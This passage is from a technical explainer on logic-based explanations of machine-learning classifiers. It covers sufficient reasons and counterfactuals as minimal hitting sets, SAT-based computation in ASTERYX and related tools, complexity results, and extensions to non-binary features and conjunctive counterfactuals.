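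Boumazouza and colleagues report these three sufficient reasons. The derivation does not yet prove that there are no others, since another set of values might prevent two simultaneous votes without holding any particular pair of trees at 0, but the list of counterfactuals rules this out.

### Each list determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the counterfactuals, and vice versa.

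Every set of feature values that suffices for the prediction hits every counterfactual, meaning that the two have at least one feature in common. If they had none in common, one could carry out the counterfactual without changing any value in the sufficient set. The class would then change even though the values that guarantee it stayed the same, which is impossible.

Now suppose a set hits every counterfactual but does not suffice. Some input then has all the values in the set but gets the other class. The features in which it differs from the instance contain a counterfactual that the set does not hit, which contradicts the assumption. So the sufficient sets are the same as the sets that hit every counterfactual, and the minimal ones are the same too. Similarly, in the other direction, if changing a set of features cannot change the class, then the values of all the other features suffice,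 and they contain a sufficient reason that the set does not hit.

The four counterfactuals are {X₄, X₁₂}, {X₅, X₁₂}, {X₅, X₉} and {X₄, X₅}. A hitting set that contains X₅ already hits the last three, so it needs only X₄ or X₁₂ to hit the first. A hitting set without X₅ needs X₁₂, X₉ and X₄ to hit the last three. This gives {X₄, X₅}, {X₅, X₁₂} and {X₄, X₉, X₁₂}, so the list of sufficient reasons was complete.

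Conversely, each counterfactual must hit all three of these reasons. A set with X₅ hits the first two and needs one more feature from {X₄, X₉, X₁₂} to hit the third, which gives three counterfactuals. A set without X₅ needs X₄ to hit the first reason and X₁₂ to hit the second. These two features also hit the third, so {X₄, X₁₂} is the fourth counterfactual.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey by Joao Marques-Silva, traces the duality to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis. Reiter asked which components of a faulty device might be broken, and his answer was the minimal hitting sets of the groups of components that cannot all be working. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves that the duality also holds when some of the instance's values are unknown. The proof uses the same two steps, first for hitting sets in general and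 then for minimal ones.

The survey also notes that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation. In the voting example, both lists use the same four features, X₄, X₅, X₉ and X₁₂. The four other features that the forest tests appear in neither list.

### Finding one explanation

To find a sufficient reason, the algorithm starts with all the soft clauses and tries deleting them one at a time. After each deletion, a solver checks whether the remaining soft clauses still contradict the hard ones. The deleted clause stays out if they do and is restored permanently if they don't. A restored clause remains necessary because later deletions only make the set smaller, so a single pass through the features produces an MUS. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used the same procedure on neural networks in 2018.

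In the voting example, a pass from X₁ to X₁₆ deletes X₁, X₂ and X₃, which the forest does not use. It also deletes X₄, since X₅ = 0 and X₁₂ = 0 still force class 0. It keeps X₅, because trees 1 and 2 could otherwise both vote 1. Of the remaining features, it keeps only X₁₂, which leaves {X₅ = 0, X₁₂ = 0} after 16 calls to the solver.

A pass in the opposite direction ends with {X₄ = 0, X₅ = 0}. A pass finds the third reason, {X₄ = 0, X₉ = 1, X₁₂ = 0}, only if it tries to delete X₅ before the other three features. Because the order determines which reason is found, a user who would rather not see a certain feature in the explanation can try deleting it first.

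A search for a counterfactual works in the opposite direction, adding clauses instead of deleting them. The solver first looks for an assignment that satisfies the hard clauses alone. Suppose that it returns an input of class 1 that differs from the instance in X₄, X₅, X₉ and X₁₂. The other 12 soft clauses are then compatible with class 1 and can all go in at once. The remaining four go in one at a time if the formula stays satisfiable:

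1. X₄ = 0 can go in, because trees 1 and 3 can still vote 1.
2. X₅ = 0 cannot, because trees 1 and 2 would both vote 0.
3. X₉ = 1 can go in, because tree 3 can still vote 1 if X₁₂ = 1.
4. X₁₂ = 0 cannot, because tree 3 would then vote 0 and only tree 1 would remain.

After only five solver calls, the two clauses left out form the MCS {X₅, X₁₂}. Ignatiev and colleagues observed in 2020 that computing an abductive explanation takes more solver calls than computing a contrastive one.

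### Listing all explanations

To list all the counterfactuals, one adds a hard clause after each search that excludes the counterfactual just found. After finding {X₄, X₁₂}, for example, one adds ¬X₄ ∨ ¬X₁₂, which requires at least one of the two features to keep its value. This also excludes every larger set of changes that contains both. In the voting example, the hard clauses become unsatisfiable after four such additions, so the list is complete.

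No similar clause works for sufficient reasons. Excluding all inputs with X₄ = 0 and X₅ = 0 would change nothing, because these inputs have class 0 and the hard clauses already exclude them. *Towards Efficient Axiom Pinpointing of EL+ Ontologies* (2015), a paper on finding the axioms responsible for a conclusion, describes this as the main difficulty in listing MUSes. Early methods avoided it by computing the MUSes as the minimal hitting sets of all the MCSes, but they could not produce the first MUS until they had listed every MCS.

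ASTERYX takes this route too. It lists the MCSes with a tool called EnumELSRMRCache, which uses a 2018 algorithm by Grégoire, Izza and Lagniez. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, the sufficient reasons then follow easily from the duality. But they ran the tool with a time limit, and an incomplete list of counterfactuals can produce false reasons. Suppose that the search in the voting example stops before it finds {X₄, X₅}. The minimal hitting sets of the other three counterfactuals are {X₄, X₅}, {X₅, X₁₂} and {X₉, X₁₂}. The first two are sufficient reasons, but {X₉, X₁₂} is not, because flipping only X₄ and X₅ changes the class to 1 even though X₉ = 1 and X₁₂ = 0 stay the same.

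Calling the solver once more for each candidate prevents this error. If the candidate's clauses contradict the hard clauses, the candidate is a sufficient reason. It is also minimal, because removing any feature would leave it with no feature in common with some counterfactual already on the list. If the clauses do not contradict, the solver returns an input of class 1 that leads to a missing counterfactual. For {X₉, X₁₂}, any such input has X₄ = 1 and X₅ = 1, so the failed test adds {X₄, X₅} to the list. Alternating between finding candidates and testing them can produce reliable sufficient reasons before the list of counterfactuals is complete.

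### Explaining a prediction of class 1

An instance of class 1 does not contradict the formula, so the method uses the negated formula described earlier, with ¬y in place of y. The hard clauses then require class 0, which contradicts the instance, and the rest works as before.

Take the member from the last row of the table, who differs from the original instance in X₄ = 1 and X₅ = 1. The forest predicts "Republican" because trees 1 and 2 vote 1. Flipping X₄ or X₅ alone brings the prediction back to "Democrat", since tree 3 votes 0 and one more lost vote is enough. A third counterfactual flips X₁₁ and X₁₆ together, which turns tree 2 to 0. The minimal hitting sets of {X₄}, {X₅} and {X₁₁, X₁₆} are the two sufficient reasons:

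- X₄ = 1, X₅ = 1 and X₁₁ = 0
- X₄ = 1, X₅ = 1 and X₁₆ = 1

The two votes that changed the prediction from "Democrat" to "Republican" thus do not suffice for "Republican" by themselves. X₁₁ and X₁₆ were not part of the explanations of the original instance because tree 2 output 0 for that instance regardless of their values.

### What "declarative" means

Boumazouza and colleagues call their approach declarative because it needs no search algorithm of its own. They encode the model and the instance as clauses, and a general tool finds the explanations. They explain in their shorter account that this lets them use off-the-shelf tools for listing MUSes and MCSes. A faster tool can replace an older one without changing the encoding.

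The encoding can also account for features that nobody can alter, like a loan applicant's age. If the El Salvador vote were such a feature, moving the clause ¬X₅ from the soft to the hard clauses would leave {X₄, X₁₂} as the only counterfactual. Given X₅ = 0, either X₄ = 0 or X₁₂ = 0 alone would then be a sufficient reason. Additional hard clauses could also rule out impossible inputs, such as a person who is both unemployed and working full-time.

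### A query language for explanations

Someone may also want to know which sufficient reason is the shortest, or whether all of them contain a certain feature. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) propose ExplAIner, a language for writing such questions as logical formulas, much like database queries. It is for models with binary features and two classes.

Its variables stand for partial instances, in which some features have values and others are blank. The sufficient reason {X₄ = 0, X₅ = 0}, for example, is a partial instance with two values and 14 blanks. Four basic relations are available:

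- x ⊆ y means that y contains all the values in x.
- x ≼ y means that x has at most as many values as y.
- AllPos(x) means that every way of filling the blanks in x gives class 1.
- AllNeg(x) means that every way of filling them gives class 0.

From these, Arenas and colleagues build a formula wAXp(x, y), which is true if the values in y suffice for the prediction of the instance x, whether or not y is minimal. A sufficient reason is then

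AXp(x, y) = wAXp(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬wAXp(x, z)).

Replacing z ⊂ y with z ≺ y, which means "z has fewer values than y", makes the formula define a shortest sufficient reason. In the voting example, all three reasons satisfy the first formula, but only the two with two features satisfy the second.

ExplAIner can also express whether a feature occurs in some sufficient reason or in all of them. In the voting example, X₄, X₅, X₉ and X₁₂ each occur in at least one, and no feature occurs in all three. Other queries find the smallest change that alters the prediction and the largest change that does not. In this example, the smallest flips two of the member's votes and the largest flips all 16. With all 16 flipped, only tree 1 would vote 1, and the forest would still predict "Democrat".

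An earlier language, FOIL, from *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), has only the relation ⊆ and a test for class 1. Arenas and colleagues prove that it cannot define a shortest sufficient reason, even for decision trees. Their proof uses a model that predicts 1 if all the features in at least one of two blocks are 1. When every feature of the input is 1, each block is a sufficient reason, and the shorter block is the shortest one. But for any FOIL formula, one can make the blocks so large that the formula cannot distinguish two blocks of equal size from two whose sizes differ by one. The relation ≼ in ExplAIner makes this comparison possible.

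FOIL also allows queries about decision trees that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, would take more than a polynomial number of solver calls. ExplAIner prevents this by restricting how "for all" and "there is" may alternate in a formula. Each query then needs only a fixed number of calls, however large the model, provided that AllPos and AllNeg are quick to check, as they are for decision trees and certain kinds of circuits.

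The guarantee does not extend to random forests in general. A forest can represent any CNF with m clauses with one small tree per clause and m − 1 trees that always vote 0. Class 1 then wins only if every clause is true. Checking AllNeg for such a forest is therefore as hard as showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, which is the task ASTERYX needs a solver for.

An ExplAIner query checks a proposed explanation but may not help find one. To find explanations, Arenas and colleagues define a more limited language, Opt-FOIL, in which a query consists of a condition and an order of preference. The procedure finds any partial instance that meets the condition, uses the solver to look for a better one, and repeats until there is none. It needs only a polynomial number of solver calls, again provided that AllPos and AllNeg are quick to check. A user can also ask for a set of values that suffices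 for two instances at once, or for a second sufficient reason by adding the condition that it must not contain the first.

Arenas and colleagues prove what ExplAIner can express and how many solver calls it needs, but they report no experiments. The 2021 paper on FOIL, a predecessor, includes a prototype, experiments and sample queries on data about student performance. Five of the six people behind ExplAIner also wrote an earlier paper, *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023), which describes two related languages and a partial implementation that uses SAT solvers. The implementation can answer all of that paper's sample queries, but only for decision trees.

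## How many explanations are there, and how long does it take to list them?

The voting example has four counterfactuals and three sufficient reasons. Larger models can have hundreds of thousands, and listing them all can take far longer than finding one. Boumazouza and colleagues measured the size of the formulas, the number of counterfactuals and the time it took to list them, mainly on images of handwritten digits.

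### The ASTERYX experiments

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Boumazouza and colleagues made every pixel either black or white and trained a separate binarized network for each digit to decide whether an image shows that digit ("one-vs-all"). They report results for the digits 0, 2, 5, 6 and 8. They also trained neural networks on three smaller data sets: SPECT (heart scans), MONKS (artificial logic problems) and Breast-cancer.

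Boumazouza and colleagues picked about 1,500 MNIST images at random, though their shorter account gives 1,000 to 1,500 for each network. The surrogate for each image was a forest of ten trees, each at most 24 tests deep. The listing tool had up to 600 seconds to find all the counterfactuals. The formula sizes in the table are averages.

| Black box | Variables | Clauses | Fewest counterfactuals | Average | Most | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
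|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 0 | 1,979 | 5,540 | 10 | 35,790 | 285,219 | 21.49 | 234.18 |
| MNIST, digit 2 | 2,172 | 6,050 | 13 | 63,916 | 546,005 | 42.11 | 600 |
| MNIST, digit 5 | 2,481 | 6,856 | 10 | 99,174 | 633,416 | 77.72 | 600 |
| MNIST, digit 6 | 2,270 | 6,293 | 15 | 79,520 | 640,868 | 50.86 | 531.16 |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 2,059 | 5,727 | 6 | 4,846 | 65,554 | 2.35 | 35.08 |
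| SPECT | 2,758 | 7,921 | 15 | 204 | 700 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| MONKS | 2,883 | 8,146 | 3 | 15 | 41 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Breast-cancer | 6,069 | 16,907 | 11 | 947 | 5,541 | 1.5 | 10.7 |

Building a formula took about a second for the digits and at most 3.42 seconds on any data set, and a few thousand clauses are very few for a modern solver, so the formulas themselves are not the obstacle. A formula's size is also a poor guide to the number of counterfactuals. The breast-cancer formulas are the largest but have fewer than a thousand counterfactuals on average. The formulas for 0 and 8 are almost the same size, yet there are about seven times as many counterfactuals for 0 as for 8.

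The listing time depends mostly on the number of counterfactuals. For each of the five digits, dividing the average count by the average time gives between 1,300 and 2,100 counterfactuals per second.

For the digits 2 and 5, the longest run lasted exactly 600 seconds, so the tool reached its time limit before the list was complete. The average and maximum counts for these two digits are therefore lower bounds, and so are the average times. Boumazouza and colleagues do not report how many runs the limit cut short. The highest count in the table, 640,868, is for the digit 6, where all runs finished in time, but some image for 2 or 5 may well have more explanations.

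A classifier with few features can have this many explanations. Suppose a classifier has 22 binary features and predicts 1 if at least 11 of them are 1. If all the features of an instance are 0, flipping any 11 of them is a counterfactual, and there are 705,432 ways to choose 11 features out of 22. Boumazouza and colleagues note that the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of clauses, and conclude that users need scores to choose among them.

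### Are there as many sufficient reasons as counterfactuals?

Boumazouza and colleagues give no counts of sufficient reasons, citing a lack of space, but they state that the numbers are "of the same order of magnitude". This is not true in general, though it holds for the voting example and the classifier with 22 features. That classifier's prediction stays at 0 as long as at least 12 features are fixed at 0, so it has one sufficient reason for every choice of 12 features, or 646,646 in total.

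If m features are divided into m/2 pairs and the counterfactuals are exactly these pairs, then by the hitting-set duality each sufficient reason contains exactly one feature from each pair. There are two choices per pair, so there are 2^(m/2) sufficient reasons. With m = 20, there are 10 counterfactuals and 1,024 sufficient reasons. With m = 40, there are 20 counterfactuals and more than a million sufficient reasons.

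Even a small decision tree can behave this way. One example with m = 20 tests x₁ first. If x₁ = 1, the tree outputs the value of x₂. If x₁ = 0, it tests x₃ and outputs the value of x₄ if x₃ = 1, and so on up to x₁₉ and x₂₀. If x₁, x₃, …, x₁₉ are all 0, it outputs 0. The instance has 0 for every feature, so its class is 0.

- Flipping x₁ alone leads to x₂, which is still 0. Flipping x₂ alone has no effect because the tree never tests it. Flipping both gives class 1, and the same holds for each of the other nine pairs.
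- Any input of class 1 must have two 1s in some pair, so there are no other counterfactuals.
- Keeping one feature of each pair at 0 guarantees class 0, and nothing less does. Each of the 1,024 sufficient reasons therefore contains ten features.

This tree has only 20 tests and is 11 tests deep, well within the experiments' depth limit of 24. A forest of ten copies of this tree makes the same predictions and has the same explanations, so a surrogate of the kind ASTERYX uses can have a hundred times as many sufficient reasons as counterfactuals.

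The imbalance can also go the other way. If a classifier predicts 1 only when each of the ten pairs contains at least one 1, the all-zero instance has 1,024 counterfactuals and ten sufficient reasons. The claim may still hold for the forests in the experiments, but the counts of counterfactuals are not enough to confirm it. For the digits 0 and 5, at least one image had only ten counterfactuals. If these were ten disjoint pairs of pixels, the image would have 1,024 sufficient reasons, and if they were ten disjoint sets of three pixels, it would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

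A short list of counterfactuals can lead to a very long list of sufficient reasons, which increases the listing time. The known algorithms convert one list into the other in time that is quasi-polynomial, slightly worse than polynomial, in the combined length of the two lists.

### Finding one explanation instead of all

Finding a single explanation takes little time. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, the solver finds the first counterfactuals almost immediately. Finding a sufficient reason takes at most one solver call per feature, or 784 calls for an MNIST image.

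Izza and Marques-Silva timed the search for a single sufficient reason on much larger forests, with 100 trees each, for 32 data sets. The search took less than a second on average for all but three data sets. One of the exceptions had 64 features and ten classes, and its formula had 36,708 variables, about 15 times as many as the MNIST formulas. Searches on that data set took 2.78 seconds on average and 14.64 seconds at most. The method was faster than Anchors on more than 96% of the 8,746 instances.

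A user can ask for as many explanations as time allows, from one to all of them. *MARCO*, an algorithm from satisfiability research, lists sufficient reasons and counterfactuals in one search. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* reports that a similar algorithm worked well for decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules.

Another option is to store all the explanations in one formula. Ji and Darwiche compute the "complete reason" for a prediction, a condition on the instance's feature values from which both kinds of explanation follow. For the tree with 20 features, it is

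(x₁ = 0 ∨ x₂ = 0) ∧ (x₃ = 0 ∨ x₄ = 0) ∧ … ∧ (x₁₉ = 0 ∨ x₂₀ = 0).

Each of the ten clauses corresponds to a counterfactual, and each way of choosing one value from every clause gives a sufficient reason. Ten short clauses thus represent 1,024 sufficient reasons. For a forest, getting the complete reason requires the computationally intensive compilation described earlier.

For a single decision tree, one can also count the sufficient reasons without listing them. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reduces this to model counting (counting the assignments that make a formula true) and finds it practical in many cases. The same technique also computes how often each feature value occurs in the sufficient reasons.

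### How hard are these problems in theory?

Complexity theory studies how computing time grows with problem size in the worst case. A problem counts as efficiently solvable if the time grows at most polynomially, for example with the square of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Satisfiability belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

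Checking a proposed sufficient reason for a random forest means showing that it has no exceptions and that every value in it is necessary. The first condition is in coNP because a short proof exists whenever it fails, namely an exception, which is an input that has all the reason's values but gets a different class. The second is in NP because it can be proved by giving, for each value, an input that keeps the other values and gets a different class. Problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition form the class D^P. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that this check is D^P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class.

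Their proof uses the dual of the construction that turns a CNF into a forest. It starts from a disjunction of conjunctions and adds trees that always vote 1, so that a single true conjunction is enough for class 1. The sufficient reasons of the forest are prime implicants of the formula, and checking whether a conjunction is a prime implicant was already known to be D^P-complete.

A single decision tree is much easier to explain. A set of feature values suffices if it makes every leaf of the other class unreachable, which one can check leaf by leaf. A sufficient reason can therefore be found in polynomial time, as *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes. To list all the counterfactuals, one records which features would have to change to reach each leaf of the other class and keeps the minimal sets. A tree cannot have more counterfactuals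 than leaves, but *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* proves that it can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, even counting only the shortest.

ASTERYX's forests of ten trees lie in between. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that explaining an ensemble remains intractable even if each of its models has a constant size, but that small ensembles of decision trees can be explained efficiently. One way is to go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and count the votes. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of trees, but ten trees with 20 leaves each have about ten trillion combinations.

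*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer classification that separates such cases. If k is the number of trees and n is the size of the input, an algorithm can take time f(k) · nᶜ, where c does not depend on k, or time n^f(k), where the exponent grows with k. Going through the combinations of leaves takes the second, slower kind of time, so the fact that it is polynomial for ten trees does not explain why the experiments ran quickly. A solver is still useful because it can rule out many combinations at once.

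### Shortest and approximate explanations

Finding a shortest explanation can be harder than finding a minimal one, especially for sufficient reasons. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) summarize earlier results in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For a decision tree, finding a shortest counterfactual takes polynomial time, but finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard. For a neural network, finding a shortest counterfactual is NP-hard, and finding a shortest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which is believed to be harder still. Researchers later proved similar hardness results for tree ensembles.

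The difference arises because a single input of the other class is enough to prove that a short counterfactual exists, whereas proving that a short sufficient reason exists requires finding a small set of values and ruling out every exception to it. Darwiche and Ji (2022) find the same asymmetry in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* when listing shortest explanations for a range of models, including decision trees. All the shortest contrastive explanations can be listed in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard.

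Allowing some exceptions can make sufficient reasons shorter, but it makes them harder to compute. The chosen values then only have to keep the prediction the same with a probability of at least δ, such as 0.7, when the other features vary at random. Bassan and colleagues recall that even finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for a decision tree.

Fixing an additional feature can lower the probability of the class. For example, the function κ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ assigns class 0 to the instance (1, 0, 0). If all inputs are equally likely and only x₃ = 0 is fixed, three of the four remaining inputs have class 0, so the probability is 0.75. Fixing x₁ = 1 as well lowers it to 0.5. Deleting one feature at a time no longer guarantees a minimal reason, because a set that fails the test may contain a smaller set that passes it.

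Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if one averages the probability over all instances instead of explaining a single one. Fixing an additional feature then never lowers the average, so deleting features one at a time produces a minimal set. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any model that computes its predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. But this set shows which features largely determine the model's predictions overall, so it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

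## What changes when features take more than two values or there are several labels?

ASTERYX assumes binary features and a black box with a yes-or-no output. But a loan file also contains ages, incomes and job types, and a restaurant review classifier may give one review several labels. A solver can handle both cases, though the formula needs additional clauses, and a minimal correction subset (MCS) may no longer show which change to make.

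Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use the example of a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, overweight and has blood type A. A classifier judges her susceptible to a disease. One contrastive explanation is her age, and the other is her weight and blood type together. Weight has two other values and blood type has three, so there are six ways to change both. Only three of them change the prediction, as one can work out from what Ji and Darwiche report about the classifier:

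| New weight | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | susceptible | not susceptible | not susceptible |
| Underweight | susceptible | susceptible | not susceptible |

With binary features, the MCS {weight, blood type} would allow only one change. Here the MCS doesn't specify the new values, but the solver does find some, because it has to produce a satisfying assignment to show that the formula is satisfiable without these two soft clauses. That assignment might contain normal weight and type O, which is one change that works, but it doesn't include the other two.

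Ji and Darwiche therefore define explanations that can list several values. One such explanation for Susan is that the prediction changes whenever she has blood type O and is not overweight. Listing several values also makes sufficient reasons more informative. For example, {at least 55, type A} is a sufficient reason in the usual sense, but type B would have led to the same prediction, so the more general reason is {at least 55, type A or B}. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) likewise replaces single values with sets or intervals, and shows that the hitting-set duality still holds for these explanations.

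### Categories and numbers as clauses

Izza and Marques-Silva give each value of a categorical feature its own Boolean variable, which is true when the feature has that value. Hard clauses must then ensure that exactly one of these variables is true. For the 12 months, one clause requires at least one variable to be true, and 66 clauses, one for each pair, prevent any two from both being true.

A feature with more than two values can have a single soft clause or one for each value. In the earlier example, an unemployed applicant needs a full-time job to get a loan. A single soft clause for "job = none" leaves the new value open. With a soft clause for each value, the MCS contains "none" and "not full-time". Each value is a binary variable, so the change is fully determined, with "none" becoming false and "full-time" becoming true. The disadvantage is that one change of job counts as two flips,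 which can distort a search for the shortest counterfactual. There are also more sufficient reasons, since "none" and "not full-time" each explain the refusal.

Numbers need a little more care. A decision tree compares a number with thresholds, for example "age ≤ 30", and only the thresholds that occur in the forest matter. Two ages between the same neighbouring thresholds follow the same path in every tree. One variable per threshold is therefore enough, such as a₃₀ for "age ≤ 30" and a₄₀ for "age ≤ 40". Anyone aged at most 30 is also at most 40, so the hard clauses must include

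¬a₃₀ ∨ a₄₀.

With more thresholds, one such clause for each neighbouring pair is enough. Ten thresholds divide the ages into 11 intervals, but ten unconstrained variables have 1,024 assignments, 1,013 of which match no age. Izza and Marques-Silva instead use variables for the intervals, with auxiliary variables to keep the encoding compact when there are many intervals.

A forest of three small trees shows what can happen without the clause. The first tree votes for a loan if the applicant is at most 30, the second if the applicant is over 40, and the third if the applicant has a job. Two votes are enough. A 35-year-old without a job gets none. Writing e for "has a job", the solver finds three counterfactuals:

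- {a₃₀, e}: be at most 30 and have a job.
- {a₄₀, e}: be over 40 and have a job.
- {a₃₀, a₄₀}: be at most 30 and over 40.

Nobody can follow the third piece of advice, and adding the clause ¬a₃₀ ∨ a₄₀ removes it. The clause also shortens a sufficient reason. Before it is added, having no job explains the refusal only together with one of the two facts about age, but afterwards it is sufficient by itself, because no applicant can get the votes of both other trees.

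### Constraints from the domain

Other knowledge about which inputs can occur has the same effect. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. If the formula f describes class 1 and the formula D describes the possible inputs, then the sufficient reasons for class 1 are those of

D → f,

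which is true for every impossible input. Gorji and Rubin prove that each sufficient reason found without the constraint contains one found with it, so a constraint can shorten reasons but never forces them to be longer. In an encoding like ASTERYX's, one gets these reasons by adding D to the hard clauses, so that the solver looks for exceptions only among possible inputs. It might seem more natural to use D ∧ f, which assigns impossible inputs to class 0. But then a reason for class 1 has to rule out the impossible inputs too, and this gives the longest reasons of all.

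In their example, a company uses a classifier to shortlist graduates according to four courses: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The classifier accepts a student who took only the first two, and the sufficient reason is that the student took both. However, the curriculum requires everyone to take probability or logic, makes probability a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, and admits students to knowledge representation only if they take artificial intelligence or logic. Under these rules, knowledge representation alone is a sufficient reason, because anyone who took it without logic must have taken the other two courses, and the classifier accepts that combination too.

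Counterfactuals may also need limits on what a person can change. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) covers fixed features, features that can only increase, and changes that depend on each other. Age can only increase, so the 35-year-old cannot become 30, and the hard clause ¬a₃₀ leaves {a₄₀, e} as the only counterfactual. This clause should be removed when computing sufficient reasons, because it would make "at most 40" look sufficient for a refusal, although a 29-year-old with a job gets the loan.

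### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

A counterfactual may fail if something else in the file changes, so Ignatiev and colleagues look for a form that includes what has to stay the same. Their example uses the function κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ and the instance v = (1, 0, 0), which has class 0.

The contrastive explanations {x₂} and {x₃} do not express this, and neither does the closest-world counterfactual in the sense of Stalnaker and Lewis, "x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1". To compute that counterfactual, a solver has to list all the closest inputs of the other class. There may be exponentially many, or infinitely many if a feature is a real number.

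The new form, a conjunctive counterfactual, has three parts:

- a minimal set C of features to change,
- a witness y, an input of another class that differs from v only on C and supplies the new values, and
- a support K, a set of features that keep their old values.

Together they must satisfy

∀x: (xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in C, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in K) → κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

The remaining features are free. For C = {x₂}, the witness is (1, 1, 0) and the support is {x₁}. If x₂ is set to 1 and x₁ stays at 1, the class will be 1 whatever x₃ is. For C = {x₃}, the support is empty.

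Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the possible sets C are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the witness and the support are what the new form adds. The definition requires neither binary features nor a measure of distance. It also leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Find a contrastive explanation C and a witness y.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the prediction at y.
3. Remove the features in C from this sufficient reason. The rest is the support.

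The third step works because every sufficient reason for y contains all of C. If one left out a feature of C, resetting every feature outside that reason to its value in v would preserve the new prediction. The resulting input would then differ from v on only part of C, which is impossible because C is minimal. In step 2, the algorithm therefore tests only the features outside C. For the witness (1, 1, 0), it tests x₁ and x₃. It keeps x₁ because the input 010 has class 0, and drops x₃ because 111 has class 1.

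In the voting example, flipping X₄ and X₅ changes the prediction to "Republican". The new prediction has two sufficient reasons, {X₄ = 1, X₅ = 1, X₁₁ = 0} and {X₄ = 1, X₅ = 1, X₁₆ = 1}, so the support is either X₁₁ = 0 or X₁₆ = 1. As long as the member keeps one of these votes and the two flipped ones, the other 13 can change without undoing the counterfactual.

### What the guarantee costs

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 tabular data sets with 7 to 60 features. They explained up to 200 instances from each, 3,755 in total, for two types of model. One was XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees, here 50 per class. The other was a small neural network of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They used a MaxSAT solver for the trees and, for the networks, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes under linear constraints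 with some whole-number variables. Each explanation could take up to five minutes.

| Explanation | XGBoost: mean size | XGBoost: mean time (s) | ReLU: mean size | ReLU: mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 9.0 features | 1.53 | 19.7 features | 0.24 |
| Contrastive explanation | 2.0 features | 0.78 | 2.1 features | 0.06 |
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 2.0 changed, 8.2 kept | 2.10 | 2.1 changed, 20.6 kept | 0.31 |
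| Closest-world counterfactual | 118 inputs | over 51.87 | – | – |

A conjunctive counterfactual takes about as long as a contrastive explanation and a sufficient reason together. The closest-world method ran out of time on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. The mean of 51.87 seconds includes these as 300 seconds each, so the true mean is higher. Among the runs that finished, the number of closest inputs (strictly, regions between the trees' thresholds) ranged from 1 to 17,697. Ignatiev and colleagues did not run this method on the networks, whose numerical inputs can take infinitely many values.

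The guarantee covers much more for the trees than for the networks. On average, 58.3% of the features were free for XGBoost. Some of these are features that the model never uses. In an extreme case, the data set "promoters", the model uses only one of 58 features. Among the features the models do use, 48.9% were free. For the networks, only 17.4% of the features were free, and in 21.8% of cases none were, so the guarantee applied to the witness alone. One reason is that many witnesses lie almost on the boundary between two classes. An optional step that moves the witness away from the boundary without changing any further features raised the share of free features to 22.2% and cut the cases with none to 11.8%.

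### Comparison with methods that return a single point

Most counterfactual methods return one new input and promise nothing about others. Ignatiev and colleagues compared theirs with three of them:

- DiCE was designed to offer several diverse counterfactuals. In this experiment it drew random samples, and Ignatiev and colleagues kept one result per instance.
- Growing Spheres samples points in rings around the instance and widens the search until it finds another class.
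- The method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell uses numerical optimization to find a point that has the desired prediction and is close to the instance.

The fifth column shows how often the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features than the point did, ties included.

| Model | Method | Valid points (of 3,755) | Mean features changed | Conjunctive changes no more | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
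| XGBoost | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 87.24% | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 95.31% | 5.52 |
| XGBoost | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.59 | 100% | 41.13 |
| ReLU | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 79.92% | 0.41 |
| ReLU | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 97.24% | 27.55 |
| ReLU | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.12 | 99.73% | 4.16 |

DiCE is the closest competitor. It was about four times as fast on XGBoost, and on some data sets it changed fewer features. For XGBoost on "twonorm", it changed 2.65 features on average, while the conjunctive counterfactuals changed 3.46. This can happen because the set C is minimal, but not necessarily the smallest possible. Wachter's method minimizes the total amount of change rather than the number of features changed, so counting changed features puts it at a disadvantage.

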